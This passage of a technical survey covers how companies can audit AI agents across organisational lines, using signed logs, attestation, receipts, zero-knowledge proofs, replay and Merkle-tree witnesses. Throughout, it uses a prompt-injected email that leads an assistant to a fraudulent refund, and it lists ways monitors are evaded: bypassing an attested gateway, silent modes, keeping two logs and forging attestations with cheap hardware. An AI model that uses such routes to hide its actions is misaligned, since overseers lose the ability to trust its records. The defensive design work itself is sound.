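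B can't solve this by asking a language model whether a history looks complete. Claude-sonnet-5 labeled 7 of the 14 records with an omission as unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest records. Deepseek-v4-pro labeled honest records as unfaithful more often (11 of 14) than records with an omission (8 of 14).

### Numbering the records and publishing the log head

Any defence has to make one of the premises false. Sequence numbers target the third. If A's mediation layer numbers its records and B receives 1, 2 and 4, B can tell that record 3 is missing. But if a gateway removes the last of four records, B receives 1, 2 and 3 and finds no gap. The request itself should therefore include the log head, signed by A. The log head is the hash of the newest record, and it commits A to the whole chain.

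In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) propose placing separate software at each of five points that an agent can't avoid: model calls, tool calls, messages to other agents, writes to memory and delegations. The software signs and numbers what passes through, so a missing entry leaves a gap that can trigger an alarm as soon as the next entry arrives. Before the system starts, its operator publishes a list of the channels it covers and the known ones it doesn't. A partner can then tell whether evidence has disappeared or the operator never promised to collect it. Like Li and Xia's design, HANSARD is an architecture without test results.

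Numbering helps only if an action can't take effect without a record. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026), which proposes signed logs for experiments run by agents, explicitly requires this. Instructing an agent to log its own actions isn't enough, because a fault or a compromised operator could skip the entry. A's mediation layer can meet the requirement as *Bounded Agents* does, by storing each record before the action runs.

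A dishonest A can still number only the events it wants B to see. The email gets no number, so B sees no gap in the sequence. Sardianos and colleagues accept that nobody can defeat a dishonest recorder within one trust domain. At best, its records will contradict those of another domain.

A could also deposit its log heads with an outside party every few minutes. It then can't rewrite the entries those heads cover unnoticed, and partners who compare heads can find out whether A has shown them different versions. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) examines such a design for agents' logs, with heads stored on a blockchain. If an attacker takes over the agent's computer, the stored heads expose changes to older entries but can't guarantee that new entries are true. More frequent deposits shorten the part of the log that an attacker can still alter unnoticed, but don't eliminate it.

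| Defence | Gateway removes a record | Compromised model at A | Dishonest A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence numbers | leaves a gap, unless the record was the last | can't skip a number if the mediation layer assigns them | numbers only what it wants to show |
| Signed log head in the request | exposes the missing record, even at the end | can't change the head | signs the head of a chain without the email |
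| Log heads deposited with an outsider | exposes the missing record if B compares heads | can't change the deposit | can't rewrite old entries, but can leave new ones out |
| Records kept by another party | may show the missing event | can't change the other party's records | may contradict A, if the other party is honest |

Only the last row adds evidence that A didn't write, which makes the first premise false. Dai and colleagues kept a ledger outside the software that ran their agents, in the sandbox that all messages to and from the model passed through. By comparing the ledger with the agents' own records, they detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. B doesn't control a comparable point at A, so it would need somebody else's records.

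The services that A's agent calls could provide evidence of what it did. In *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), each service signs a receipt for the call it received and publishes it in a public log. A's mail provider could issue such a receipt when the assistant fetches the email, and A couldn't forge or change it. But the service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it. The method therefore helps A supervise its own agent or hosting provider, but B would still depend on A to disclose the contents. Figuera also points out that valid receipts don't prove that none are missing, and that services currently have little reason to issue them.

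Outside records are more useful for disproving a claim than for proving it. If A reports that the task has paid out nothing and C's log shows a $300 payment for it, that record refutes the report even if many others are missing. Confirming the report, as Kelbert and Pretschner showed, would take information from every system that could have made a payment. Zhao therefore allows three verdicts on a claim: supported, contradicted and undecidable. B will usually find the claim "this task read nothing untrusted" undecidable.

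The same problem affects monitors that check for the absence of an event. *APPA* lets a policy require that an action has not happened, and checks this against a log that its own monitor writes. This is sound within A as long as the monitor sees every such action. If B applied the same condition to a history from A, the check would wrongly pass when the history omitted the action.

B can also avoid the second premise by requiring an exact approval for every payment, as C could with its macaroons. B then checks that approval instead of relying on the absence of a record.

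### When a request arrives with no history

For some time, most requests will arrive without any history. Dalugoda cites a 2025 survey in which only one of 30 deployed agent systems signed its requests. B therefore needs a default for requests without history, and its choice determines how much legitimate work it blocks.

Under any default, a request without a history must never receive more permission than the same request with the worst possible history. Otherwise a gateway, or A itself, could get a tainted refund through by deleting the record. So for the count rule, B can't start the total at $0 when the task identifier is missing. It could keep one total for all of A's unidentified requests, or refuse to pay any of them.

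Suppose B receives 1,000 requests without a history each day. Of these, 600 are to make a payment, 100 to change a customer's billing details and 300 to check whether an invoice is open. B has rules restricting payments from tainted tasks but none about billing details.

| Default | Go ahead at once | Blocked or waiting | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 1,000 | shuts out almost every current partner |
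| Treat as tainted and unapproved | 400 | 600 | allows the changes to billing details, because no rule covers them |
| Restrict to harmless actions | 300 | 700 | depends on a correct list of harmless actions |
| Ask a person each time | 0 | 1,000 | takes about 33 hours of work a day at two minutes per request |

Treating the task as tainted needs no new rules, but it covers only the actions B has already thought of. A list of harmless actions also covers the ones B has forgotten. B has to compile this list carefully, since even a question about an invoice can reveal customer data to the wrong party. MCP's rules for tools are similarly cautious. Stacklok's *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems* explains that clients should assume a tool without annotations may be destructive and may deal with outside parties.

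Taint from a default also spreads like any other taint. In a simulation of agent systems, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, 2026) found that the number of agents and the distribution of tools among them strongly affect how far labels spread. Better design reduced the loss of useful work but couldn't prevent all of it, so such systems also need a way to lower labels.

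B can postpone the decision until a sensitive action depends on it. *APPA* does this for data recorded as "Unknown", trying at that point to determine the label with a method approved in advance and refusing the action if it can't. B's agent could then look up the order and prepare the refund before anyone has to establish where the request came from. In APPA's tests, agents achieved 64.2% to 91% utility, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. These figures are for the whole system, so they don't show how much postponing the decision contributed.

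The number of approvals needed from a person varies widely between defences. *SPIDES* (2026) compares two for agents that use a web browser. SPIDES itself needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, and SOPGuard needed 0.22. But SOPGuard needs fewer partly because it doesn't check attacks that stay within one website, so a low number of approvals isn't necessarily a good sign. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) suggests two measures that B could apply to its own traffic: the total number of approvals in successful tasks, and the share of tasks that finish with at most *k* approvals. Both assume harmless tasks and a person who always agrees, so they measure the burden on people and not the quality of their decisions.

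For refunds, the person should preferably be at A, where somebody can read the email.

B can use different defaults for different companies. If a partner has agreed to send histories and one is missing, something has failed or somebody has removed it, so B should refuse and ask the partner to send the request again. For other companies, B could allow harmless actions and hold each payment until it has an approval. Li and Xia also describe a temporary mode for outages, where the receiver goes ahead, records what was missing and sets a deadline for checking it later. That could work for a change B can reverse, such as new billing details, but a refund to a fraudster's account may be impossible to recover by the time the missing record arrives.

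## Backing a claim without handing over the log

Suppose A sends B a refund request and claims that its assistant read no untrusted content beforehand. B wants evidence for this "clean claim", but A's log contains customers' private records and reveals how A runs its business. A could sign just the word "clean", but a signature doesn't show that the policy code ran correctly, as *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) notes about receipts for policy decisions.

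B needs some evidence from outside A's control. It could come from hardware that A can't alter, or from the other parties to A's calls. Hashed fields and zero-knowledge proofs let A reveal less of its log, but they don't ensure that the log is accurate.

### A monitor that its operator can't change

Whoever controls a computer can normally read a program's memory and change what the program does. A's administrators could therefore make A's monitor report "clean" for every task. Many server processors can prevent this by running the program in a trusted execution environment (TEE). *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) compares a TEE to a sealed room inside the chip. The processor encrypts the program's code and data in memory and shields them from the operating system and its administrators.

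Remote attestation lets B check from a distance which program is running in the TEE. For A's monitor, it could work like this:

1. When the monitor starts, the processor records a hash of its code, called a measurement.
2. The monitor creates a signing key that never leaves the TEE.
3. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement and the monitor's public key.
4. B checks the report against the chip maker's published keys, and compares the measurement with that of a monitor it has approved.
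5. B accepts later statements signed with the monitor's key.

B then learns the monitor's verdict and the identity of its code, while A's log stays private. But B, or somebody it trusts, must first examine that code, because a badly written monitor can give a wrong verdict even when the attestation is genuine.

### Confidential MCP

Confidential MCP applies this idea to tool calls. *cMCP*, the project page of an open-source implementation, describes a gateway that runs in a TEE and receives every tool call from the agent. At startup, the gateway adds the hash of its policy files to the attestation report. It then allows, blocks or redacts each call and appends the call and the decision to a hash chain. At the end of a session, or after each call if the operator prefers, it signs a record containing the measurement, the policy hash and the endpoints of the chain.

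According to Siddique, the record shows which tools ran and how the policy decided each call. If it lists no mailbox or web tools, B has some support for the clean claim, though B also learns which other tools A uses. A dishonest A could still get around the gateway in three ways:

- It could connect the mailbox directly to the assistant. The email would then bypass the gateway, and the record would remain valid.
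- It could serve the email through a tool called `internal_notes`. The attestation covers the gateway but not the tool server, although the project plans to extend it.
- It could read the email in one session, copy the new bank account, and request the refund in another session.

To prevent all three, A would have to run the whole agent in an attested environment that has no unmonitored inputs and carries taint from one session to the next. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) sketches a boundary of this kind around an agent's model, memory, credentials and tool checks. The boundary covers outside tools and storage only partly or not at all. The paper lists attestation across chains of agents as an open problem, so C couldn't yet rely on an established method for checking A's and B's environments together.

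B also has to check how A configured the gateway. By default, the gateway blocks forbidden calls. In `advisory` mode it logs them but lets them through, and in `silent` mode it neither blocks nor logs them. There is also a development mode that needs no special hardware. The record identifies the platform, but the fields listed by *cMCP* don't include the enforcement mode, so B would need another way to confirm it. Attestations stay valid for 24 hours by default. As of July 2026, the software was a developer preview, and its verifier had checked genuine reports from AMD and Intel hardware.

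*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) puts an auditor, rather than a monitor, in trusted hardware. A verifier uses the auditor to question a company that holds private data. A formal check of the design covered the case where the company gives the auditor both a clean and a malicious version of the same file. But if A gives the auditor a log that never contained the email, there may be no second version to find.

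### Forged attestations for under $1,000

Trusted hardware is weaker when its operator can open the machine. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that records the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The device cost less than $1,000 to build, using second-hand parts and simple soldering. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

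The attack works because the processors encrypt memory deterministically, so repeated data produces recognizable encrypted values. While a machine created a signature with one of Intel's attestation keys, Chuang and colleagues recorded the encrypted entries of a table used in the calculation. They then recognized which entries the machine read back and worked out the key. The machine was one that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, and with its key they could sign attestation reports for software running with no protection. On AMD hardware, they extracted a signing key from a program in a protected virtual machine.

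According to SecurityWeek, Intel and AMD both published advisories but consider physical attacks outside the scope of their protections. Intel has indicated that it can't fix the encryption in current processors with an update. Some operators have responded by checking that the hardware is in a secure data center, or by accepting only processors on an approved list.

If A owns its servers, its operators could use this attack to forge a "clean" claim, and four fraudulent refunds of $300 would pay for the equipment. If A rents servers from a cloud provider, A's staff normally can't reach the memory. B should therefore ask for evidence of where the machine is, as well as a valid attestation. B then relies on the chip maker and the cloud provider instead of A.

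### Receipts from the other side of a call

The service that answers a call can sign a receipt for it, as in Figuera's design. If B can obtain the receipt, A can hide the call only if the service helps.

*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026), an individual draft that expires on 27 October 2026, defines a format for such receipts. A receipt lists the tool, the decision (allow, deny or rate limit) and the time, and can include a hash of the policy. Whoever runs the gateway that makes the decision signs the receipt. If A runs the gateway, the receipt is just another statement by A, but if C or A's mail provider runs it, the receipt has an outsider's signature.

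Two companies can each issue a receipt for the same action and match them by an optional field called `action_ref`:

`action_ref` = *H*(agent, type of action, required permissions, time).

If both companies use the same values, including the time, they get the same hash. The hash doesn't cover the amount or the bank account, and the draft forbids putting tool arguments in receipts. For a refund, the companies should therefore add the optional hash of the arguments. Without it, a receipt for a payment to the old account might match a request to pay the new one.

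Receipts show which calls a service handled, but the clean claim is that certain calls didn't happen. To support it, A's mail provider would have to sign a statement such as "A's assistant fetched no messages between 10:00:00 and 10:00:09". Farley's format has no such statement. Its receipts also lack sequence numbers, although an issuer can link them by hash to expose a gap in the middle. B would also need a signed statement from every service the assistant could have read from, including any second mailbox B doesn't know about. If A runs its own mail server, no outsider handles the call.

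Receipts suit the count rule better, because C knows what it has paid out. But the draft's receipt for spending reports the used share of a budget only as a range, to keep the exact budget secret. With a $500 cap, "medium" means that C has paid out between $125 and $375. Another $300 would fit under the cap if C had paid out $125, but not if it had paid out $375, so B would need the exact total.

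As with Agent Cards, B must get the issuer's key from a source it already trusts. The draft recommends rejecting receipts more than 24 hours old. Within that time, A could present one receipt for two refunds unless the companies add a unique value to each receipt.

### Opening one field of a signed record

An outsider's record may contain more than A wants to show B. With selective disclosure, the outsider signs hashes of the record's fields, and A chooses which fields to reveal. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, by Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, defines a format for this called SD-JWT, which is now an IETF proposed standard.

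Suppose an attested monitor issues A a record with four facts: untrusted sources, private data read, approvals and the amount paid so far. For each fact, it creates a short text, called a disclosure, such as:

`["k3PzQ81vTn", "untrusted_sources", "none"]`

The first value is random, to prevent guessing. The monitor puts the hashes of the four disclosures into a token and signs it. A sends B the token and only this disclosure. B hashes the disclosure and looks for the result in the token. If the hash is there, B knows that the monitor signed this field and learns nothing about the contents of the other three.

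A can also keep the untrusted sources field closed if the monitor wrote "the email" there. B therefore has to require this field and treat the task as tainted if it is missing. A separate field for each event wouldn't work, because A could open only the harmless events and B couldn't tell that a closed field contained the email. Fett and colleagues discuss a related danger for fields that limit a token's validity.

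Selective disclosure also doesn't make the issuer any more honest. If A signs its own record, a field it discloses is no more reliable than A simply saying "clean".

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* already records a user's permission in SD-JWTs called mandates. In an example from AP2's *Payment Mandate*, a user allows an agent to spend up to $200 at approved merchants, and the agent authorizes a $199 payment. The approved merchant appears in the signed mandate only as a hash. To reveal the merchant, the agent sends the random value with the merchant's identifier, name and website. If the user had approved ten merchants, the agent could reveal one and hide the other nine. AP2 requires agents to present only the disclosures the verifier needs.

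AP2 combines mandates with receipts from other parties. The payment processor must return a signed receipt whether it accepts or rejects a payment mandate, and the parties can use the mandate and receipt as evidence in a dispute. To enforce a budget across several payments, a verifier has to track the total itself, as C would for the count rule.

Mastercard maintains a similar draft, *Verifiable Intent*, in which each party sees only the fields relevant to its role. As written, neither specification would support the clean claim, because the fields cover what the agent may buy and how it may pay. A draft published through the IETF similarly criticizes Verifiable Intent because its constraints don't tie an action to the state of the world when the agent acts. AP2 also doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so A and B would need their own rules for passing a mandate on.

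### Proving a verdict about a hidden log

With a zero-knowledge proof, A can convince B that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. Suppose A has already given B the head *h* of its log of events *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ. Using the automaton from the taint rule, A would prove that it knows events for which

commit(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ) = *h* and *δ*(*q*₀, *e*₁ … *e*ₙ) = clean.

B knows *h* and the rule, and learns only that both equations hold. B doesn't have to trust the program that calculated the verdict, as it would with an ordinary signed verdict.

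Such proofs take much longer to create than to check. Zhou (2026) measured several in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* and cites an estimate for BAID, a system that proves that a complete language model ran. Software breaks the statement to be proved into elementary equations called constraints.

| Statement proved | Constraints | Time to create | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six opened fields belong to a signed record of 16 | not applicable | 15 ms | 14 ms |
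| Two texts of 1,024 characters match closely enough | 19,238 | 174 ms | 1.3 ms |
| Two texts of 4,096 characters match closely enough | about 73,000 | 750 ms | 1.3 ms |
| A model with 7 billion parameters ran correctly (BAID) | about 10 billion | about 120 s | about 10 ms |

None of these is a proof about a monitor, but the second and third rows both work out at about 10 microseconds per constraint, which allows a rough estimate of how long one would take. A common way to prove a SHA-256 hash uses about 25,000 constraints for each 64 bytes of input. A's first three records, at 500 bytes each, would then need about 600,000 constraints, or 6 seconds. A log of 100 records would take over three minutes. Hash functions designed for such proofs would be much faster, and the automaton itself adds little time.

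A could also prove that its monitor's design satisfies a rule without revealing the design. In one scheme from *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026), the work required grows with the square of the number of states, although the final proof stays tiny. This is easy for a two-state taint monitor, but a monitor that counts to $500 in cents has 50,001 states, or about 2.5 billion pairs of states. The proof also wouldn't show what happened in this refund, because it would cover only the design.

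Some proposals for agents are less ready for use than their descriptions suggest. Aegis was the first proposal for proving policy compliance over private agent data, according to *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026), but its published proof times came from a simulation. *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* (2025) describes a design that leaves MCP unchanged and proves facts about message counts and hashes after a session ends. If B's agent pays during that session, the proof arrives too late. The design also needs setup data from a trusted authority. In many proof systems of this type, whoever creates that data could forge proofs by keeping certain secrets.

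Like a signature, a zero-knowledge proof can't show that A's log is complete. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* calls this the source-integrity gap.

*INTCC* (2026) narrows the gap by combining a proof with trusted hardware. The attested software commits to a record of its own execution, then proves that the record obeys an information-flow policy without revealing it. Because the hardware attests to the record, INTCC doesn't have to prove every step of the execution, which saves a lot of work. If A used such a system, the clean claim would cover everything the attested software read. The claim could still be false if the assistant read something elsewhere or if the attestation was forged.

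### Running the model again

Zhou's design has three parts. The first is a certificate that contains a hash of the agent's tools and names its model. If the agent gains a tool, the hash no longer matches and the agent loses its access. The second is a replay check. If a model gives nearly the same output whenever it receives the same input, an auditor can rerun it and compare the results. The third is a ledger of interactions, which both parties sign and which stores only hashes of what they exchanged.

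Zhou considered 12 attacks:

| Result | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Prevented | adding a tool; replacing a tool's code; giving a sub-agent too much authority; pooling several agents' credentials; forging a certificate chain; delegating too many times |
| Detected | using a forged certificate for the wrong model; altering a ledger record; inserting a phishing link into an output |
| Settled afterwards | shifting blame to another agent |
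| Traced afterwards | injecting false content through a tool; injecting instructions that spread to later agents |

The first ten mainly tested whether the code follows its own rules. The fraudulent email belongs in the last row, so the design could help an investigator find it but wouldn't stop the payment.

Checking a certificate took about 0.1 milliseconds and adding a ledger record 0.45 milliseconds. In a test with five agents and real model calls, all the checks together added about 10 milliseconds to a run of about 60 seconds. That total includes recording what a replay would need, but not the replay itself, which takes about as much computation as the original model call.

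How well replay works depends on the model. Zhou sent the same prompts repeatedly to nine models from seven providers, with settings meant to remove randomness. The share of positions at which two outputs had the same character averaged 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.617 for GPT-4.1 and 0.169 for Kimi K2.5, compared with 0.114 for outputs of different models. These models are no longer current, and the score understates similarity because one extra word near the beginning shifts everything after it. But even the measure that best separated genuine from substituted models, which was based on shared words, had two error rates that added up to about 41%. One mismatch is therefore weak evidence of cheating. Zhou cites better results from earlier work, including identical outputs on fixed hardware, so a company that controls its own servers could probably do better.

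Many checks are more informative than one. If a model passes *n* randomly chosen checks, then with confidence 1 − *α*, the share of requests on which it would fail is at most

*ε* = 1 − *α*^(1/*n*).

For 50 checks and 99% confidence, this is about 9%. Up to about 90 of 1,000 daily refunds could still come from a different or manipulated model, and an attacker would try to make those the valuable ones.

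Replay can sometimes expose an omission that signatures can't. Suppose A gives an auditor the context that supposedly produced the refund request, but leaves out the email. When the auditor runs A's model on that context, the model has no source for the new bank account, so its output should differ from what A sent. But A could put the account into a fake internal record, and the outputs would then match. Replay also doesn't detect that a model was manipulated. If an honest A includes the email, the model will probably follow its hidden instructions again, and the check will pass.

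The auditor has to see the whole context, which is what A wanted to keep private. Zhou proposes a zero-knowledge proof that the two outputs match, but whoever reruns the model still needs the input. The proof also doesn't show which model produced the second output. If one agent's model is too unpredictable to replay, the auditor can't check any agent after it either, because the auditor can't confirm the input those agents received. Zhou leaves taint tracking to other systems and assumes that organizations are honest and that the ledger's operator never omits a record, so the design mainly protects honest companies from compromised agents.

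### Comparing the evidence for the clean claim

| Evidence | What B learns | Whom B must trust | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's signature alone | the word "clean" | A | whether the claim is true |
| Attested monitor | the verdict and the monitor's code identity; with Confidential MCP, also which tools ran | the chip maker, whoever has physical access to the machine, and whoever reviewed the code | that nothing bypassed the monitor and that no earlier session read the email |
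| Receipts from other parties | the calls that each service reports | each service not to collude with A | that A used no other mailbox or source |
| Selective disclosure | the opened field | whoever signed the record | that the signed field is true |
| Zero-knowledge proof over A's log | that the rule gives "clean" for this log | A, for a complete log; in some systems, whoever created the setup data | that the log includes every event |
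| The same proof over an attested log | that the rule gives "clean" for what the attested software recorded | the chip maker, whoever has physical access and, in some systems, whoever created the setup data | that nothing reached the assistant by another route |
| Replay by an auditor | the auditor's result; the auditor sees the context | the auditor, and A for the context | that A didn't replace the email with a fake internal source |

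## Reconstructing events from several organizations' logs

Suppose both refunds go through, and a week later the real customer complains that no money has arrived. The companies need to know which of them broke a rule, so that the right one bears the loss and the same attack doesn't work again. Logs can help them find out, but can't recover $600 from a fraudster's account or make a leaked record secret again.

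Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) showed in *PeerReview* how computers run by organizations that distrust each other can answer such questions. If a faulty machine affects a correct one, the evidence eventually identifies a machine at fault, and a correct machine can always defend itself against a false accusation. They call this accountability. They say it isn't sufficient by itself where a fault does irrecoverable harm, such as when a cash machine dispenses money. The benefits of accountability are indirect. For example, the threat of public embarrassment may lead a company to configure its software more carefully.

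### Six steps, three of them in advance

An investigation across companies could work like this. The first three steps have to be in place before anything goes wrong.

1. **Agree on identifiers.** Both refunds have the same task identifier, and B passes it on to C. Trace identifiers can help to find the entries, though they prove nothing.
2. **Log at both ends.** A records each request it sends, and B records each request it receives.
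3. **Commit regularly.** Every few minutes, each company signs a short value that fixes the contents of its log so far and gives it to outsiders.
4. **Exchange proofs.** After the complaint, each company hands over the relevant entries and proves that they were in the log it committed to.
5. **Join the records.** The investigator matches the entries by task identifier and message hash, and draws the graph of what led to what.
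6. **Judge the result.** The investigator runs the agreed rules over the graph.

For the second step, Haeberlen and colleagues make the sender and receiver commit to each message. A logs each request before sending it and attaches a signed hash of the log entry. B checks the signature, logs the request with A's signed hash, and replies with a signed hash of its own entry. If the logs later disagree, these signatures often show which side changed its log.

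| A's log | B's log | What the investigator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| the request, with B's signed reply | the same request | A sent it and B received it |
| the request, with B's signed reply | no such entry | B removed the entry or keeps a second log |
| the request, without a reply | no such entry | nothing certain: the request may have been lost, or B ignored it |
| no such entry | the request, with A's signed hash | A removed the entry or keeps a second log |
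| the request | a different amount, without a valid signature from A | a gateway altered it or B invented it; B should have rejected it either way |

PeerReview classes a machine that fails such a check as "exposed" or "suspected". It is exposed if somebody holds proof that it misbehaved, and suspected if it has not answered a message or a demand for its log. A suspected machine can clear itself by answering, since a slow network looks the same as a refusal.

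The companies also have to keep their logs long enough. Haeberlen and colleagues recommend keeping them for months, because a fault can stay undetected if a company deletes the entries before the evidence emerges.

### A Merkle tree with four entries

The head of a hash chain is a short value that commits A to its whole log. But to prove that an old record belongs to the chain, A has to supply every record after it. With a Merkle tree, A can prove this by supplying the record and only a few hashes. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) defines the kind of Merkle tree that public logs of website certificates use.

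Take the first four entries in A's log: the assistant reads the email (*e*₁), reads the customer's record (*e*₂), delegates the first refund (*e*₃) and delegates the second (*e*₄). A hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, is left:

```
           root
          /    \
         g      h
        / \    / \
       a   b  c   d
       |   |  |   |
      e1  e2  e3  e4
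```

*a* = *H*(0, *e*₁), and likewise for *b*, *c* and *d*

*g* = *H*(1, *a*, *b*), *h* = *H*(1, *c*, *d*), root = *H*(1, *g*, *h*)

The leading 0 or 1 prevents anyone from passing off an inner node of the tree as an entry.

An **inclusion proof** shows that an entry is in the tree. For the first delegation, A sends the investigator *e*₃, *d* and *g*. The investigator computes *c* from *e*₃, then *h* from *c* and *d*, then the root from *g* and *h*, and compares the result with the root that A signed earlier. The investigator sees neither the email nor the customer's record, as long as A added random values to the entries before hashing them.

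A **consistency proof** shows that a log has only grown. Suppose A had already published a root when the log had three entries:

root₃ = *H*(1, *g*, *c*).

To prove that the four-entry tree extends this one, A sends *c*, *d* and *g*. The investigator uses *g* and *c* to recompute the old root, and all three to recompute the new one. If A had replaced the email with something harmless in the meantime, *a* and therefore *g* would be different, and A couldn't find hashes that produce both roots.

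Both proofs stay small as the log grows. With a million entries, an inclusion proof has at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256, and a consistency proof has at most 21. Some log designs can also prove that a particular entry is absent, but this would be little help with the email, because the entry would also be absent if A never wrote it.

### One company with two logs

A could keep two trees, showing B the one above and the investigator another that starts with *e*₂. Each tree is internally consistent, so every proof from either one passes. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log can get around their checks by showing different clients different versions, and conclude that clients have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

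Haeberlen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a server that has ten units of storage. It grants eight to one client and five to another but keeps a separate log for each, so both logs look correct. In the same way, A could hide overlapping shares of the $500 cap until B and C compared what they had received.

A witness, which is an outside party, makes this comparison routinely. It receives each new signed root, or checkpoint, and adds its own signature only if a consistency proof links the checkpoint to the last one it signed. If the witness has signed a checkpoint that covers the email, A can't get it to sign a tree that omits the email. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, one witness is enough to show that a log only grows, but it takes several to show that everybody sees the same log. *tlog cosignature*, a specification for witnesses' signatures, lets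 clients require a minimum number of these signatures before they trust an inclusion proof.

That number has to allow for dishonest witnesses. A post on the mailing list of Sigsum, a project for transparency logs, describes the best attack: each version of the log gets signatures from all the dishonest witnesses and from half of the honest ones. With *n* witnesses, of which *f* are dishonest, each version can then collect

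*f* + (*n* − *f*)/2 = (*n* + *f*)/2

signatures. With five witnesses and one dishonest, this is three, so B and C should each require four. They can still get four if the dishonest witness refuses to sign anything. Both conditions can hold only if fewer than a third of the witnesses are dishonest.

B and C also have to rely on the same witnesses. If two parties trust entirely different witnesses, a log can show each party and its witnesses a different tree without anyone noticing, according to another post on the Sigsum list.

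Witnesses don't examine what the entries contain, so the same ones can serve almost any log. Transparency.dev reports 15 purpose-built witness devices held by trusted custodians. The three companies could also act as witnesses for each other, as Haeberlen and colleagues suggest for federated systems. But in their tests on a peer-to-peer email system, five witnesses per machine raised average traffic from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second. If the system has to catch every fault, traffic grows with the square of the number of machines, which hardly matters for three companies but would matter for a large network.

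### SCITT and private logs

SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust, is the current standard architecture for signed statements in such logs. The IETF published it in June 2026 as RFC 9943. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, wrote it for statements about software, such as lists of components. But the log's operator doesn't need to understand the contents, so A could also register records of its agent's actions:

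1. A signs a statement, for example the hash of its record of the first delegation, and submits it to a transparency service.
2. The service checks A's signature and its own registration policy, then appends the statement to its log.
3. The service returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the statement is in the log.
4. A attaches the receipt to the statement. B can check it without contacting the service.

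The service also has to log its own policies, so that an auditor can later repeat the checks under the rules that applied at the time.

Birkholz and colleagues note that a receipt, like a signature, doesn't show that a statement is true. They add that A can register some statements and withhold others, so B should accept only statements with a receipt from a service it trusts. That rule would force A to register the delegation it sends to B, but not the email, which B never expects to receive.

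Their warning about order matters for the taint rule because statements may enter the service's log in a different order from the one in which A signed them. An investigator who finds the approval after the email in that log can't conclude that the approval came later. A might have signed it on Monday and registered it on Wednesday. Hash links between the records are better evidence of order, though a company that nobody is watching can rebuild them.

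Registering every step with an outside service may be too slow or expensive for a company whose agents produce thousands of records a day. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft from August, proposes that each company keep its log private and publish only checkpoints. A would declare a maximum interval between checkpoints, so a missing one would be a warning sign. A witness has to compare each checkpoint with the last one it accepted from A and treat a mismatch as evidence that A has changed its log. A transparency service that registers a checkpoint without this comparison shows only that the checkpoint existed at a certain time. A witness that A runs itself counts only as a copy of the log.

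A can rearrange its newest entries until the next checkpoint reaches a witness. With a five-minute interval, A has time to rewrite its entries for the whole refund, which takes 18 seconds from the email to the reply to the customer. The signed hashes that A attached to its two requests remove most of this opportunity, because B already holds them when it pays. For a task that never leaves A, only the checkpoint interval limits how far A can backdate entries.

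Mih acknowledges that checkpoints can't show that A has only one log or that A entered every record in it.

### The Context Lineage proposal

*Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (Malkapuram, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) applies Merkle logs to A2A. Each agent signs an event for every action. The event contains the agent's identifier, the time, the type of action and a hash of the context, such as the policy version. A lineage store adds the event to a Merkle tree. An agent that receives a request can check the events of the agents before it and refuse to continue if a proof is missing or a signature doesn't match.

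The federated proof server collects inclusion and consistency proofs from several logs, checks them and signs a package with the results. An outside auditor then goes through the chain of events and checks the actor's signature, the proof server's signature and the link to the previous event for each one. In the refund case, the auditor could get proofs for A's delegation and B's payment from one place, without access to either complete log.

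Malkapuram and colleagues illustrate this with FedRAMP, the US government's security authorization for cloud services. An official first approves the boundary of the system under review. One agent then inventories the system, another scans it for weaknesses and a third assembles the security plan. People approve the inventory, the remaining risks and the plan. Each approval is a signed event in the same log, so an assessor can see which evidence the approval refers to.

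The paper reports no experiments, and the design is less complete than its description suggests. In the FedRAMP example, each new root is a hash of the previous root and the new event. This forms a hash chain, which wouldn't give the short proofs of a Merkle tree. If auditors rely on the proof server's signature instead of rechecking the proofs, they also have to trust whoever runs the server, and three companies in a dispute could find it hard to agree on who that should be. Malkapuram and colleagues leave extending the design to federations of several domains for future work.

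In *BlockA2A*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead use a blockchain to store proofs of important interactions, such as a task's inputs and outputs, where all the organizations can see them. They note that inconsistent logs at different organizations hinder accountability. Most of the security operations took less than a second. A shared ledger makes it harder for A to show B and C different versions, so it partly replaces witnesses, but it contains only what A submits.

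### When intact records don't support the conclusion

After joining the records, the investigator has to decide what they show. In PeerReview, a witness replays the logged inputs through a reference copy of the machine's software and compares the outputs with the log. This works only for deterministic software, which excludes many language models, but developers can choose which part of a system to replay. A's monitor is a small automaton, so an auditor could treat the model's tool calls as inputs and replay only the monitor. Haeberlen and colleagues also mention checking the record directly against a specification, which is simpler still if the companies have written their rules as automata.

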